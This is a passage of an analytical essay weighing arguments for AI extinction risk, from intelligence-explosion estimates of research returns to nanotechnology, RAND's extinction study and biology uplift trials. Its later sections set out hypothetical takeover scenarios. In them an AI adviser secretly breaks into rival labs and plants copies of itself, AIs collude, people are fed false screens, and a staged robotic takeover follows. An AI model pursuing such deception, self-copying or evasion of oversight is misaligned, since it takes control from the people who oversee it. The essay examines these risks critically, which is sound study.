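The first doubling time matters as much as r does. If it is a year instead of a month, r = 1.2 puts the runaway point nine years away, which is too slow to be a fast takeoff. If it is three days and r is 0.9, progress slows from the start, but Eth and Davidson calculate that software would still double 30 times in the first year, which they equate to about five years of progress at the early 2025 rate. An AI could therefore become much more capable within a year even without an explosion.

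### Published estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, converted those gains into equivalent computing power and measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated r at about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

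In other fields the institute had little more than an average rate of improvement over several years, and it counted the people publishing papers as the effort. These are the central estimates:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles called SAT problems | 3.5 |
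| The whole US economy, for comparison | 0.25 to 0.32 |

Four of the software estimates are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. The one for image recognition, probably the closest of these to modern AI, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the loop depends partly on the computing power needed to run one.

Eth and Davidson used largely the same numbers but reached a more dramatic conclusion. They argued that the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which might double r, and new capabilities, which might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in a software-only explosion would lack the growing supply of chips that past researchers had. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at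 the top it takes 71% as long. They consider an explosion plausible, while Epoch AI puts most weight on the chess estimate and finds no strong evidence that software alone could cause one. The adjustments on both sides are mostly judgement, and they are larger than the gap between 0.83 and 1.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

The reduction to account for fixed hardware may be far too small. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, and a million extra researchers can't all run experiments on the same chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI work out how this could affect the self-improvement loop.

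They estimate that leading laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing power and one-third on people. In the standard economic model they use, this means that doubling the researchers without adding chips multiplies useful research by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. An explosion would then need an r above 3, and all of their estimates are lower. With an r of 1.4, each doubling would ordinarily take 18% less time than the last, but with this bottleneck it takes 30% more. If no amount of thinking can replace experiments, no value of r produces an explosion.

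Eth and Davidson gave several answers to this objection. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could catch design mistakes before wasting a run. And some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need little computing power.

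But the savings help only if small experiments remain informative. If the best system is as far beyond GPT-3 as GPT-3 was beyond its predecessors, researchers may learn little about it from testing a GPT-3-sized model. Some ideas work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Someone who measures the fourfold gain after years of buying chips will overestimate what researchers could achieve without buying them.

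Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because he guesses that companies compare successive models every few months, too short a time for computing power to grow much. In another invented example, new algorithms are about three times as efficient as last year's by the usual method, and 2.5 times as efficient when both are tested at last year's scale. Companies could settle how large the error is by publishing the real figures. His correction concerns how to measure past gains, though, and doesn't show how many new ideas researchers would find with a fixed budget for experiments.

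Ho and Whitfill would like to test that directly, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also say their estimates could be too low, because they may have overstated how fast research effort has grown. No laboratory has yet multiplied its researchers a thousandfold while keeping its chips fixed, so every estimate of r for that situation is an extrapolation.

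Training time also limits how fast AI could improve itself. The most powerful models have needed months of continuous pretraining, and a new model must be trained before it can help design the next one. Developers could reduce this delay by using efficiency gains to shorten training runs, or by improving a model without retraining it from scratch. Such delays are a smaller obstacle to an explosion over months than to one over a few days, as in the classic story.

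Real companies would keep buying chips, which makes acceleration more likely than in the software-only model. But progress would then also depend on factories, power stations and suppliers, which take time to build up and are hard to hide.

### Thorstad and Hanson on past growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), disputes the idea that self-improvement would quickly carry machines to many times human intelligence. He first argues that growth rarely keeps accelerating over several orders of magnitude, so anyone predicting it needs unusually good evidence. He then gives four reasons to expect a slowdown.

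Good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks are another reason, since a process with many essential parts can improve only as fast as its slowest-improving part. Physical limits also apply, as transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms and computers need energy. Finally, large improvements in inputs may produce only modest improvements in intelligence. In tasks such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring roughly linear gains in performance.

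The point about ideas getting harder to find is weaker than it first appears, because r already allows for diminishing returns. Chip research, for example, became far harder, but chips improved so much that Eth and Davidson report an r of about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for recent AI chips. Both figures may be too high, since factories also improved through practice and scale. Even so, an eighteenfold rise in difficulty is compatible with an r well above 1. For Thorstad's objection to succeed, ideas in AI would have to get harder to find faster than the AI researchers multiply.

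His objection about bottlenecks is stronger, and Ho and Whitfill's calculation quantifies it. His objection about intelligence also reveals a gap in the model. In that model, software has "doubled" when it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. Ten doublings are worth about a thousand times as many researchers, which might or might not amount to one mind that outthinks everybody. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, would have little impact on the world. More intelligence might be worth far more than extra copies, or it might be much harder to produce, but nobody has good data on either possibility.

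Thorstad disputes that growth would be sustained over a very long range. Even if he is right, AI could still improve unusually fast for a year before slowing down, and that might be enough to cause serious trouble.

Robin Hanson bases his doubts on economic history. He estimates that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people foraged, every thousand years or so after they began farming, and about every fifteen years after the industrial revolution. Each change made growth roughly 60 to 250 times faster. He thinks AI could bring another speedup of that size, which would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

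Hanson accepts that change could be fast, but he doubts that it would happen inside one project. Farming and industry spread through trade, copying and migration, and although the pioneers gained a lot, no single farm or factory came to own the world. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, with improvements scattered among many firms that buy from one another. This fits his older argument against Yudkowsky that tools improve through thousands of small insights.

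Two transitions are weak evidence for a law of history, and unlike a steam engine, software can be copied a million times and kept secret by the company that owns it. Still, Hanson distinguishes rapid self-improvement from dominance by a single AI, two ideas that are combined in the classic story. Even if the self-improvement loop runs very fast, it won't produce a single dominant AI unless one developer's lead grows faster than rivals can copy, buy or steal its discoveries.

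### Byrnes and a new kind of AI

A sudden jump could also come from a discovery. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes this case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, rather than from large language models. He thinks getting from that algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little research, at a rough guess between zero and thirty person-years.

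Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. Humans evolved as foragers, yet with essentially the same brains they invented agriculture, algebra and space rockets. He infers that a fairly simple general method of learning exists and that no one has found it yet. He expects the method to do little and attract little attention until somebody has all the important pieces. It should then improve very quickly, because the world already has far more chips than the method needs. A small, obscure team could then build superintelligence before outsiders understood what had happened.

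This route doesn't depend on r. Human researchers would make the original leap by finding the missing algorithm, though the AI might improve itself afterwards. Evidence of diminishing returns in today's software therefore doesn't count against this route. Smooth past progress in language models doesn't either, because the new algorithm would start a new trend.

The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that the last steps would be short. Neural networks were a curiosity for decades, and after they started to work, people still needed years of engineering and enormous computing power to get from recognizing images to writing programs. Byrnes can answer that the essential idea was still missing, but nobody can check that until someone finds the idea.

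Byrnes's doubts about language models are also harder to defend now than in 2025, because OpenAI's models have since produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If such systems keep improving, his algorithm would arrive in a world that already has powerful AI, so the jump would leave everyone else less far behind. These systems might also help people discover the algorithm sooner. Such a jump remains possible, but anyone who is nearly certain of doom because of it must also be nearly certain that the missing algorithm exists, is close, and will work almost at once.

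### The pretraining data of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that at first looked like the start of explosive improvement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist published a record of its models' pretraining loss and proposed using that loss as a shared measure of progress.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Averaging this over every word or piece of a word in the test text gives the loss, also called log-perplexity, which would be zero for a perfect predictor.

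According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce the mathematical breakthroughs about 0.76. These scores mean that the models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. These seemingly tiny differences came with large gains in what the models could do.

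In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of the evaluation group METR analysed the speed of the change. They plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code and fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

Self-improvement is one possible explanation, since AI now does more of OpenAI's research than it used to. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a more mundane one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and around March 2026 its president described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problem, applied the ideas its human researchers had accumulated, and used the chips it had bought in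 the meantime. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) fits this account well, noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining although they were almost three years apart. gw considers this the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

The bend could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. OpenAI did change how its models divide text into pieces, as some readers worried, but it did so with GPT-4o in 2024, too early to explain a bend in 2026.

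Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's curve and warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. In 2026, OpenAI's loss showed a break that did not appear in two capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

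Those indexes did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures shows none. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and found that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write code, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning, about a year apart.

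The evidence so far is compatible with both r = 0.8 and r = 1.2. Estimating r requires dividing the improvement in software by the growth in research effort, and OpenAI's curve shows neither. A lower loss might come from better algorithms or simply from more chips, so Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computing power used in training. A curve with one bend also looks different from an explosion, in which each doubling would take less time than the last.

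The data do show that pretraining was still producing gains, and that the pace at a leading laboratory can change abruptly for reasons outsiders learn only later. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Both men can see much more of the evidence than their critics, though they lead research at companies that profit when people believe in rapid progress.

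### What is left without an explosion

*More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by *Asterisk* editor Clara Collier, argues that their near-certainty of extinction depends on a discontinuity between the AIs that people can study safely and the ones that could kill them. If AI instead improves step by step and takes many years to go from human level to superintelligence, as the sceptics expect, Collier argues that researchers can examine systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. They can watch methods fail while failure is still survivable, and fix them. She thought the book did too little to defend the discontinuity.

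Max Harms replied that the argument doesn't need explosive self-improvement. AI systems that improve slowly still reach a point where they could together defeat humanity, so people still face Yudkowsky's "first critical try". Slower progress gives people more time, but it doesn't make evidence about weak systems apply to strong ones.

Harms is right that a gradual rise still crosses the threshold, but Collier's point is about how much the systems on either side differ. If the last safe AI and the first dangerous one are a week's progress apart and nearly identical, most of what people know about one should apply to the other, though it may not if a week of progress means a thousandfold change. Harms could answer that even a small difference in ability changes an AI's behaviour completely, because a system that can finally win has a reason to stop pretending. That claim is about hidden motives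 and has little to do with speed, so it needs evidence that training produces such motives and that tests fail to find them.

Slow progress therefore makes it harder, though still possible, to defend near-certainty of catastrophe. If slow progress gives people five independent opportunities to prevent a catastrophe, a 95% chance that all five fail means that each has only about a 1% chance of succeeding. The opportunities wouldn't be fully independent, since a race between companies could spoil all of them. A pessimist who expects slow progress can make this argument, but it requires predicting what companies and governments will do as well as how AI will develop.

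The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the same book, falls between the two sides on speed. His middle estimate is that an intelligence explosion would compress three to five years of progress into one. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart. A safety team would have to keep up with at least that much change in one year, and its tests might be out of date before it finished writing them up. But the team would still see many intermediate systems along the way and could use them to help with the research.

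His estimate doesn't require r to be above 1, either. Eth and Davidson's case with r = 0.9 and a first doubling of three days produced about five years of progress in the first year before it fizzled. The modest claim is easiest to support by assuming a year or two of very fast progress, a much weaker assumption than the endless acceleration that Thorstad attacks.

The modest claim doesn't require fast progress either. Bostrom doesn't mention speed in his two theses about goals and power, and Carlsmith reached his 5% while putting little weight on a rapid leap. An AI whose real aims differ from its stated ones is dangerous once it is capable enough, even if it took twenty years to build. Permanent disempowerment may even be easier to imagine happening over decades than quickly.

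Other parts of the classic story depend heavily on speed. If AI improves gradually, one project can't easily gain a lead over the rest of the world, because its rivals have years to catch up, and an AI can't keep its abilities secret for long, because thousands of people are using its predecessors. A takeover is also less likely to be a surprise, and it has to succeed against people who have seen weaker systems misbehave and who have other AIs to help them. It might still succeed, particularly if those other AIs have the same faults, but that needs a separate argument.

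## Whether killing everyone would take nanotechnology

An AI can't kill anyone without some physical means, however quickly it improves. In the classic story, it uses a swarm of self-copying nanomachines. These don't exist, and critics call this part of the story science fiction more often than any other. Defenders have trouble offering a replacement. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because he thought AI developers were acting irresponsibly. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that he has conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the scenarios as "sci-fi".

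Extinction is hard to bring about by any method. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to reach people everywhere and leave the few survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

### Why the nanomachines are in the story

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, lists what the nanomachines contribute to the scenario. Nobody can see them, so the AI can prepare in secret. They strike everyone at once, so nobody can fight back. They take only weeks to make, which keeps the first AI ahead of any rivals. They also make better computers than chips do, which lets the AI become smarter, and they run without human help.

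The most important property of these nanomachines is that they could copy themselves using sunlight and air. An AI that runs in data centres depends on people to generate its electricity, repair its hardware and manufacture its chips, so if it killed them, it would soon stop working too. Self-copying nanomachines would free it from this dependence quickly and invisibly. Without them, the AI would have to build an independent industry some other way, which would take longer and be much easier to notice.

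### The attempt to build a nanofactory

Past laboratory attempts provide some evidence about whether such machines are feasible. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) recounts the history of those attempts. titotal is the pen name of a physicist who simulates matter at the nanoscale.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in his 1991 thesis that people could shrink a factory to molecular size, with arms and gears that assemble materials molecule by molecule. In the early 2000s, the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project to build such a factory from diamond-like materials. They planned to place atoms one at a time, then assemble complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

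They never completed the first step. A tool that small can't grip a pair of carbon atoms and let go of them, because it has to form chemical bonds with them. titotal compares the job to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. In one of the project's own simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind in four out of five attempts, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse together. In a later simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

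Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham was the only one in the project to do experiments. Moriarty had joined after criticising the idea in a debate. His team spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images of its surface. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The team then moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. titotal found barely any work on the diamond method after 2013, and guessed that at the current rate of research nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if they ever came. Enthusiasts had been far more hopeful. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

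*Grey goo is unlikely* makes a broader technical case against any self-copying machine that is supposed to outdo living cells. For example, a microscopic machine couldn't melt its materials into shape as a 3D printer does, because heat spreads too fast at that scale. If it needed a rare element, it would run short outdoors, just as algae often run short of iron. Self-copying is clearly possible, since bacteria do it. It is less clear whether anything much more powerful than a bacterium can exist, and how long it would take to develop.

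The estimate of sixty years "at the current rate of research" is also a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected in a comment on the essay. He asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years, and guessed that the chance of some very powerful nanofactory was about 50%, but only 5% for one that used diamond-like material. titotal agreed that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is very likely possible, but expected experiments to slow the project. Somebody has to prepare samples, maintain instruments and work out why tests fail. Humans would do this at human speed, and would take years to build an automated laboratory.

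Kokotajlo replied that superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants" might need a year or two for the laboratory. titotal asked whether someone in that nation would reveal the plan, and why AIs with enough power over people to prevent that would need nanotechnology at all.

This reply changes the role of nanotechnology in the argument. In Yudkowsky's essay, a hidden AI with an internet connection and some money uses nanomachines to escape human control. In Kokotajlo's version, the AIs already control a country before they start building nanomachines. He may be right about the physics, but then the nanomachines come after the takeover and can't explain how it happened. In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* on the forum LessWrong, titotal wrote that the essay examined one proposed method and never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

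### RAND's three ways to kill everyone

In 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

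Nuclear war fitted the hypothesis best. The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population. The AI would also have to get control of the weapons or trick their owners into using them. RAND thought that present safeguards prevent this but might not if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions. Other researchers are less sure that humanity would survive. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that lists nuclear war among the threats that could end humanity this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), however, quotes the judgement that the likelihood "remains low".

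The team did consider engineered disease a plausible threat, but killing everyone this way would be difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. Even a disease that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,000. The survivors would tend to be the hardest people to reach, since isolated communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening. The AI would then have to find them and kill them in some other way. The team wrote, in a report passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, that it couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

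Deliberate climate change was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. According to Vermeer, a smaller mass of these gases than the plastic people produce each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" that could falsify the hypothesis. It also says that AI's role is unclear. Somebody would have to run an enormous chemical industry and hide its purpose and effects until it was too late to stop.

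RAND's result is therefore less reassuring than its starting hypothesis. The team found no easy route to extinction, but it couldn't exclude two of the three routes it examined. It concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any route: the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

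### Objections to the RAND study

The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that nothing would limit a very capable AI to three methods. This is true, but nobody can assess a method that hasn't been described. RAND's own report makes the objection more usefully, noting that an attacker could combine several methods so that no single one had to kill everybody. The survivors of a collapse would also be less able to withstand the next natural disaster.

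The Observatory mainly objects that RAND got the order of events wrong. Conquerors rarely begin by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. A commenter protested that this unfairly changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study methods of killing everyone, and asked for an actual strategy. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order some of its members to kill others, as past genocides show.

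The objection about order is a good one, because most of RAND's obstacles exist only while people are in charge. Communities can isolate themselves and inspectors can look for illegal factories only if somebody lets them. But the Dutch example is weaker evidence about permanent control. Germany held the Netherlands with soldiers, police and officials, and lost it five years later. An AI would need its own ways of enforcing obedience that kept working for as long as it needed people to obey.

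RAND also concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, which is why its list includes an intention to cause extinction. That seems right for an attack on today's world, but not for a world in which an AI already runs a gigantic industry. Humans have driven many species to extinction by clearing their habitats, without wanting them dead. RAND's finding about gases suggests that a large enough industry could do the same to people, if whoever ran it didn't care how it affected the air.

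### Takeover with ordinary machines

If an AI takes control before it kills people, it may not need any unusual weapon. In one scenario, an AI company relies on an AI adviser that it doesn't fully understand to decide how to train its next models. The advice is so good that the company keeps it secret and comes to depend on it. The adviser secretly breaks into competing laboratories' systems and puts copies of itself there, so that AIs that look like rivals are working together. These AIs help companies and governments build robots and drones. Each country automates its factories and its army because the others are doing so. Eventually people learn about the world only from screens that the AI controls.

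Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is a small precedent for the false screens in the AI scenario. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site while their operators saw normal readings. The conquest of the Aztecs is a precedent for the scenario's outcome. Steel, guns, resistance to smallpox and local allies were ordinary advantages, but they were enough for the Spanish to win. By the end of the AI scenario, the AI already holds most of the weapons, so it hardly matters which ones it uses.

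This story needs no physical miracle, but it does need years of successful deception. No engineer can discover that the competing systems are secretly one, and no honest AI can expose them. The plan would also fail if people kept reliable control of weapons, robot factories and biological laboratories. Some versions shorten the plan by adding a virus that any competent virologist could supposedly design to kill everyone. But nobody can calculate in advance how a new pathogen will behave in billions of people, and the more people it kills, the fewer are left to spread it.

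Turchin gives a version with fewer assumptions about intelligence. He imagines a world in which nanotechnology doesn't work and no AI can become vastly smarter than people. An AI first gains power in a single country, with human allies, and rules through human figureheads. It then builds an industry there in which robots make more robots. It attacks the rest of the world only in the third stage, combining weapons that already exist or nearly do. The AI has to build the industry before it attacks, because it would otherwise kill the people who keep it running.

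Turchin thinks the second stage might take about a year and names chip factories as the main difficulty. A year seems far too short, since a single advanced chip factory usually takes several years to build. His scenario also requires the industry to grow to about the size of the whole world economy without other countries noticing, and it is hard to see how anyone could hide that. He admits that the AI would be most vulnerable to attack at this stage, and that the pause would give other AIs time to take over other countries.

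His plan is more believable without the secrecy. If robots are useful and profitable, companies and governments will build the robotic industry themselves, in the open, and the AI only has to hide how it plans to use that industry. This takes longer than a year.

### An AI that still needs its maintainers

RAND researchers expected that if a pandemic killed enough people, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". Power stations need fuel and repair crews, and data centres need cooling and spare parts. An AI that killed its maintainers before it could replace them would soon stop working.

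This rules out the sudden version of the story for any AI that lacks both nanotechnology and a robotic industry. If the AI must survive to achieve its goal, attacking early would defeat that goal. If it doesn't care about surviving, it could still start a catastrophe, but it would probably fail to kill everyone. RAND expected an AI to need further action to reach isolated communities after society began to collapse, and by then its own computers would be failing. Turchin disagrees, and thinks an AI without robots could kill everyone and itself.

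Dependence on people would only delay an AI that can wait. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, keeps people alive because it still needs them. How long the delay lasts depends on how much industry an AI would need to carry on alone, and people disagree widely about that.

People who expect a long delay argue that modern industry is fragile. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. Much of what their workers know isn't written down. Any robots that replaced those workers would need spare parts and repairs, as would the robots that made the parts and did the repairs.

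Those who expect a shorter delay answer that an AI needs only part of the economy. It needs electricity, mines, metal, machines, transport and chips, but not farms, hospitals, schools or films. It could also use older kinds of chip or rely on a stockpile for a while. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of its working chips fail each year. About 35% would still work after ten years. If it started with 10,000 robots and could double their number every year, it would have about ten million by then.

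Most of the disagreement is about the second supposition. If the robots can make everything they need, including their own replacements, a small number of them will eventually become a large number. But if even 1% of what they need has to come from a factory whose workers are all dead, they will eventually break down. Nobody has ever run even a small industrial economy without people, so neither side can cite a test. Partial automation doesn't settle the question, because the remaining jobs may be the hardest to automate.

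While an AI depends on people, they can refuse to work for it or cut off its power, if they realise they should and aren't too reliant on it to do so. This mainly weakens the claim that extinction is nearly certain, since extinction would require people to leave that advantage unused, possibly for many years. But people would also be helping to end the AI's dependence, because customers buy robots to replace human labour.

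### What the biology evidence measures

Disease is the one route to extinction for which researchers have measured what AI contributes, though nearly all of the evidence is about AI helping people. In the largest laboratory experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the best language models of the time, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and work on five tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. The participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't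 know who had used AI.

The main test was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. AI may have helped with smaller steps. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

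The experiment was too small for the main result to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models tested are now more than a year old.

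Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems that need no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also describes a later analysis which argues that the 153-person trial understates the danger, because hands-on skill is a smaller barrier than people suppose and newer models give much better guidance. However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices were asked to plan a dangerous project with one of two recent models, and it concludes that neither model gave material help. That trial was small and had one extreme result, so it provides little evidence about whether the models have a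 moderate effect.

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached CB-1. In November, the company judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

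These judgements are getting harder to make. Anthropic had already called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than those on previous models. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on tests in which people sought expert help from the model and found its ideas and judgement inadequate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out, however, that Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5, although it had judged that the model reached only the lower threshold.

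None of this evidence measures what an AI could do on its own initiative. The 153-person trial measured how much advice helps untrained people, who may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. An AI with money could instead hire experienced people and divide the work so that none of them understood the whole. But it would also have to plan for months, recover from failures and avoid discovery, none of which is needed to give good advice in a four-hour session. The trial could therefore understate or overstate the danger from an AI acting on its own. The thresholds don't measure the ability to cause extinction either, since a weapon could kill millions of people and still leave billions alive.

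The trial does support one of titotal's points. Skill at solving problems on a screen didn't lead to comparable success in the laboratory, so an AI's brilliance at theory is weak evidence that it could quickly develop a new physical technology.

### If people survive but lose control

Most of the physical obstacles disappear if the outcome is permanent disempowerment. The AI doesn't have to reach people on every island or find a weapon that kills 99.9999% of humanity. Of the four things on RAND's list, it no longer needs the aim of causing extinction. It also doesn't need to survive without maintainers, because they are still alive and working. Turchin similarly says that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people. The AI still needs the other two things on the list, control over important systems and the ability to persuade or deceive.

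Keeping control permanently would still be hard, because as long as the AI depends on human workers, they have some power over it and might eventually use that power. The AI would have to prevent this indefinitely, by surveillance, by making people comfortable enough not to object, or by replacing them with robots after all. But it could build the robots slowly and openly, since no enemy would be left to bomb the factories.

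Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* for the judgement that today's AI can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios explains that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These are all software abilities, and none requires a new weapon or material.

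## Whether harmful goals can arise in ordinary AI systems

An AI able to take control would still need a reason to try. The argument for extinction risk requires only that ordinary training leave a system pursuing something its developers didn't intend. It doesn't require the machine to wake up and turn on its makers, as in films, though sceptics often suspect that it needs something similar.

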